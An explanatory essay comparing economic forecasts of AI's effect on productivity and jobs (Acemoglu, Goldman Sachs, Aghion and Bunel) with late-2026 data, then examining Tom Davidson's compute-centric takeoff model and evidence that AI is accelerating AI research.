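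The gap with Goldman looks slightly larger than it is because Acemoglu forecasts TFP and Goldman forecasts labour productivity. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, and the extra equipment raises output per hour further. In a standard growth model, the long-run gain in labour productivity is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a share of 0.6, Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes 1.1%. Goldman's 1.5 points a year compound to 16% over ten years, so the two forecasts still differ by a factor of about 15.

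The inputs are also inconsistent, because Acemoglu applied a saving of 27% to tasks chosen for a saving of at least 50%. Using 50% throughout would raise his result to about 1.2%, still far below Goldman's.

### Should the list of tasks stay fixed?

The main objection to this calculation is that it assumes AI's abilities and costs will stay at about their 2023 levels for ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different inputs. They argued that if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, AI will be profitable for about half of exposed tasks within a decade, and that a fall of 50% a year would raise that to about 80%. They also used higher estimates of exposure and included an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because he considered the task too narrow.

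| Input | Acemoglu (2024 draft) | Aghion and Bunel, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

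The middle estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Higher exposure accounts for a factor of three, profitability for 2.2 and the larger saving for 1.5. The argument about falling costs is convincing, but changing the profitability input alone would raise his figure only to about 1.5% over the decade. Most of the remaining gap depends on the 60% exposure figure, which is the least secure number in the table. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, not their tasks. It also isn't a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel assumed that the GDP share would be similar.

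Even so, Acemoglu's estimate relies on a list of tasks from early 2023, which almost certainly leaves out work that AI can speed up today. It is hard to say how much because newer exposure ratings disagree.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out two of the four ways he said AI could raise output. It covers automating tasks and helping people do them, but not improving work machines already do or creating new tasks and products. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins its reply with this list of four. One would expect a general-purpose technology to matter most through new products, but nobody can list them in advance, so any number for them would be a guess.

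Forecasters usually rely on historical comparisons instead. Aghion and Bunel also looked at two earlier booms and found that annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points with electricity in Europe in the 1920s and by 0.8 points with information technology in the US from 1996 to 2007. Goldman made a similar comparison. These comparisons use only technologies already known to have succeeded, so they can't show whether generative AI is one of them.

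Such booms also end. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity until everyone has them, with technologies whose effects last longer, such as the dynamo and inventions like the microscope that help people make further discoveries. None of the forecasts above counts AI's effect on research, which Aghion and Bunel, like Baily's group, treat as a major unknown.

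Other estimates are well above Acemoglu's. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London used past investment in software and data to estimate a gain in labour productivity of up to 1 percentage point a year in the US and about 0.3 in Europe. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same task-based formula as Acemoglu to records of how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. However, Anthropic sells Claude, and Claude's users are not typical workers.

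### Productivity and adoption by late 2026

US labour productivity outside farming grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is 0.6 points above the average Goldman used as its starting point in 2023, but well below the 3% its baseline implies for the boom years. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, though manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3%. Newsroom America notes in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) that the bureau's release gave no reason for the change.

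AI's effect on productivity growth is hard to detect because other factors often change growth by more from one year to the next. About a quarter of US workplaces use AI. As a rough estimate, if everyone in them used it on the quarter of work that Goldman called exposed, and saved 25% of their time on that work, the total saving would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6% of hours, or about 0.4 points a year since ChatGPT's release. The true figure is probably lower, since not everyone at those workplaces uses AI that much.

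Investment makes the data even harder to interpret, because building data centres adds to output now, whether or not the AI inside them ever saves much time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that US spending on AI hardware is running $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to Goldman's latest figures. He concludes that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

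Adoption has grown quickly but remains well short of Goldman's threshold. In a 2024 interview with Goldman Sachs, Briggs said about 5% of companies used generative AI in regular production. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25.0% of establishments now report using AI. Some of that rise comes from a change to the survey question in November 2025, when the bureau began to ask about AI in any business function. Use is above 60% in computing and publishing, and growth has slowed among the smallest businesses.

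If businesses' expectations are right, another 3.2% of establishments will adopt AI in the next six months. At that pace, half of all establishments would be using it around the end of 2030, and Goldman's ten-year boom would run to about 2040. Businesses have recently adopted AI faster than they predicted, so this pace could be too slow.

### Goldman's revisions and the layoff count

Goldman has barely changed its productivity forecast since 2023, but has become more pessimistic about jobs. In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7% of US workers, with a range of 3 to 14%. By October 2026 Briggs had raised this to as much as 9%, and expected slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Both estimates assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity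 by 15%, equivalent to about 1.5 points a year over a decade.

The press has distorted the new figure, as it did the 300 million. In June, PYMNTS ran the headline *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), although Briggs had spoken of workers who would be "reallocated to new positions" over a decade. By October, though, Briggs himself was calling them "displaced".

Goldman's 2023 forecast for output depended on most of those workers being re-employed at nearly the same productivity. Its more recent research gives some reason to doubt that they will be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that the research found lasting harm to displaced workers, and that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest and needed about five weeks longer to find a job.

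Layoffs have been few compared with these forecasts. Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 1.4% of the 15 million workers Goldman expects AI to displace. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman separately estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. The layoff count can also overstate AI's role. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, says companies are moving money from jobs to AI whether or not AI can do the work.

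Job cuts attributed to AI have not risen steadily either. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman finds the clearest job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. In August its economists described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Over the same years, construction jobs linked to data centres rose to 319,000 above their normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

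### Forecasts that can't be scored yet

Goldman Sachs's main forecast has no fixed start date. Its ten-year period begins when half of businesses have adopted AI, so weak productivity growth before then would not count against it. The bank's later forecast is easier to test because it includes dates. Goldman expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. McKinsey's growth estimate runs to 2040, and its midpoint date for automating half of today's work is 2045.

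Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends in about 2034, but nobody will be able to confirm it from national statistics, because an extra 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to distinguish from zero. A large and lasting rise in productivity growth could show that he was wrong, if economists could rule out other causes. His inputs are easier to check, especially the share of tasks where firms find AI worth paying for.

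Goldman's forecast for jobs depends on the business cycle. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. He therefore expects most AI layoffs to come in the next downturn. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank expected another year of low hiring and low firing. US payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

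## When AI speeds up AI research: Tom Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson modelled AI that speeds up AI research, which Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Acemoglu left out. Open Philanthropy published his full report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in June 2023. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He used this gap to measure takeoff speed, with fewer years meaning a faster takeoff.

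AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the mental parts of any job, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. World GDP was about $100 trillion and labour received about half, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

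Davidson built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. He kept Cotra's range for the amount of computation almost unchanged, but added the effects of rising investment and of earlier AI systems speeding up research.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

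In Davidson's model, what AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. If it doubles, the same result takes half as much computation. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI (AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional) would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020. AI at the 20% mark would take 10³². The gap is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

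The evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude (300² = 90,000). A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points, which seemed enough to get from 20% to 100%. Training a model ten times larger might take 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity. AI can be very good at some tasks and poor at others, which would widen the gap.

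Other considerations could make the gap narrower or wider. Firms find it awkward to automate half a job, so AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may already be close to AGI. But learning tasks that last a month may take over five orders of magnitude more compute than learning tasks that last ten seconds. Davidson doubted that even 10²⁷ operations, 300 times the largest training run of the time, would reach the 20% mark, so if AGI needs 10³⁶, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude.

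Suppose first that AI does not speed up its own development. Davidson expected one order of magnitude to come from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. The other three would have to come from better software, cheaper computation and more spending on chips, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That takes 3/0.4 = 7.5 years, or about eight. The largest run's share of chips grows over the same period, so this adds no extra time.

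### The feedback loop

If AI does a share x of research tasks, researchers can put 1/(1 − x) times as much work into each remaining task. Davidson assumed that output on the automated tasks rises by at least the same factor, so total research output does too. With half the tasks automated, output at least doubles.

Output can rise further because people can run many copies of an AI, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. Davidson used a standard production function from economics, in which a parameter ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. When that substitution is poor (ρ below zero), even unlimited AI work on the automated tasks raises output by no more than:

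maximum multiplier = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess was ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and 1.95. A tighter bottleneck lowers the upper limit; with ρ = −2, the exponent is 1.5 and automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most 2.8.

A simple calculation shows how much time the loop saves. If r is the share of the gap still to cross and progress runs at speed 1/r, then progress is twice as fast with half the gap left as it was at the start. At a constant speed of 1, going from r = 0.8 (the 20% mark) to zero takes 0.8 units of time. With the acceleration, it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, so it is 2.5 times faster. Davidson's simulations gave about the same ratio.

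| Estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple case | 8 |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median across random draws of the inputs | 2.9 |

The full model starts slower because it includes more bottlenecks, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the software Epoch wrote for Davidson to run the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median is lower than five years partly because the runs exclude combinations of inputs that would have made AI more capable in 2023 than it was. This shrinks the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work.

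The 10th percentile was 0.8 years and the 90th was 12.5. These figures exclude runs that did not reach full automation by 2100, which were at least a tenth of the total. The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors for the same training requirements.

Growth in these simulations is far faster than in Goldman's forecast. Two years before full automation, the median doubling time for world output was 2.4 years, or about 33% growth a year. Davidson thought this growth rate was too high, because the model assumes that firms use new AI as soon as it exists.

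He also expected superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year of AGI. If doubling the quality of software then takes 4 million years of one researcher's work, 100 times more than in 2023, and the chips can run 100 million AGIs, they could finish in about two weeks if the work divided perfectly, though Davidson allowed a month.

### Objections and replies

In a 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that the model ranks every AI on one scale. Two systems with the same effective compute may have different abilities, and some tasks may need a new kind of algorithm rather than more computation. Davidson partly allows for uneven abilities by using a wide gap. Davidson also put the probability of a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

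The model also leaves out training data. Critics warned that AI-generated text could spoil internet data and that copyright lawsuits could restrict the rest. Davidson acknowledged the omission but thought data could either slow takeoff or, if developers could expand their supply quickly, speed it up.

Delays in putting AI to use would slow takeoff, but Davidson expected them to be short in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no wary customers. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to account for such delays, and raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points because progress might come in jumps. His median estimate stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose to 20 years.

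The objection that chips are scarce is harder to dismiss, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Alexander describes the sceptics' version, in which the first few thousand AI researchers do everything possible with the available chips and the millions of others wait. Davidson's model includes this limit, but he had little evidence for how tight it is. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) discuss possible ways around both experiments that need a lot of computation and training runs that last months, but it remains uncertain whether these would work.

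Critics also thought Davidson underestimated how much parallel research teams duplicate each other's work. His model raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling it speeds progress by 62% (2^0.7 = 1.62). Lowering the power to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the online model's best-guess settings, but doubling research effort would then speed progress by only 7%, which seems too pessimistic. Duplication also matters less if AI makes each researcher faster instead of adding more of them. Critics further argued that GDP would grow more slowly than the model predicts, leaving less money for research, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set chip-making back by about 20 months. All of these would delay AGI but not necessarily lengthen the takeoff.

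### Later models

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI instead calculated the investment that would bring people the most consumption over time, and made it costly to expand chip production quickly. In an optional setting, investors are uncertain about what more compute will achieve. *GATE* still omits data and reduces progress in algorithms to a single number. Its median settings give AGI in 2034.

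At the research organisation Forethought, Davidson worked with Daniel Eth on whether software progress could keep accelerating without more chips once AI can do all AI research. That depends on whether each improvement supplies enough extra research to overcome the growing difficulty of the next one. In 2023 Davidson had estimated that each doubling of total research spending produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software. Any number above one implies acceleration, unless experiments become the bottleneck.

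Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the effect in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In its summary, they gave a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, rather than by comparison with the brain. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste produces more progress per experiment, so it can speed up research even when chips are scarce.

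The project's forecasts have moved in both directions, and they depend so much on the model's design that they deserve less confidence than their precise dates suggest. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous one, mostly because the model changed, not because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation.

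### Compute, investment and revenue since 2023

Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year once investment took off, and later by 0.4. Forethought's paper puts the recent rate at about one order of magnitude, or tenfold, a year. At that rate, his simple case takes four years instead of eight, not counting any help from AI.

The largest training run when Davidson wrote used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for the next four years, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁸, still about 3,000 times less than his best guess for the 20% mark. Either AI is still well short of that mark or his requirement was too high. With a median requirement of 10³¹ for AGI, his model gave full automation in 2033 and a takeoff of 1.7 years. The AI Futures Project found that updating the original model with recent data on compute and algorithms moves its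 median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson reasoned that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year in December 2025. Todd (2026) calculated partway through the next year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that this revenue was growing eightfold a year. A full year at that pace would bring it to $160 billion, about a third of Davidson's figure for automating 1% of tasks.

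But revenue is a poor measure of what AI could readily do. Competition can push prices far below what the work is worth. If a firm pays $20 for AI that does $200 of work, revenue captures a tenth of the value. Revenue also reflects only what customers use now, while "readily" includes everything they could set up profitably within a year. Some revenue comes from uses that replace no paid work, which biases the estimate upward.

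Davidson called the moment when investors grasp AI's potential "wake up". In his model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks (one footnote gives 3%), which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Alexander reported that Davidson expected this around 2034, but in 2023 Alexander already thought that date looked far too late. Davidson had estimated AI investment at tens of billions of dollars, a small fraction of what the US now spends on AI hardware alone.

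Investors therefore woke up long before AI earned anything like $3 trillion. They probably also woke up before AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, since Alexander was already asking in 2023 whether the wake-up had happened. Nobody has measured the share of tasks AI could readily automate, however. In the model, an earlier surge in investment makes AGI arrive sooner.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

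*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste directly by giving 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that differences in coding skill would not affect the scores. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This weakens the objection that scarce chips will stop the feedback loop, because better-chosen experiments produce more progress with the same chips.

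The interval around that result is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' advantage in compute has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores show no similar acceleration. One possible reason is that scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small gain in score counts as a large saving in compute.

Better experiments matter to Davidson's model only if they speed up progress as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to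 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers' work to increase much more than twofold. Software is only one source of progress, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that it would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better software depends on both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, which would have to increase four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

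Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but their agreement with Cotra's figure is only weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at judging such effects. If Cotra's figure is right, Davidson's formula implies that AI has automated between 54% and 90% of the cognitive work in AI research, far past the 20% mark for that field. His median estimate of the time from 20% to 100% automation in AI research was 4.3 years.

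Epoch AI's own test points to a lower level of automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a benchmark called InnovationEval. This is compatible with a large speed-up, since AI can do much of the work while people do the rest.

The METR estimate has nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Either their model badly underestimated the feedback loop or METR's estimate is too high, and the redactions make it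 hard for outsiders to tell which.
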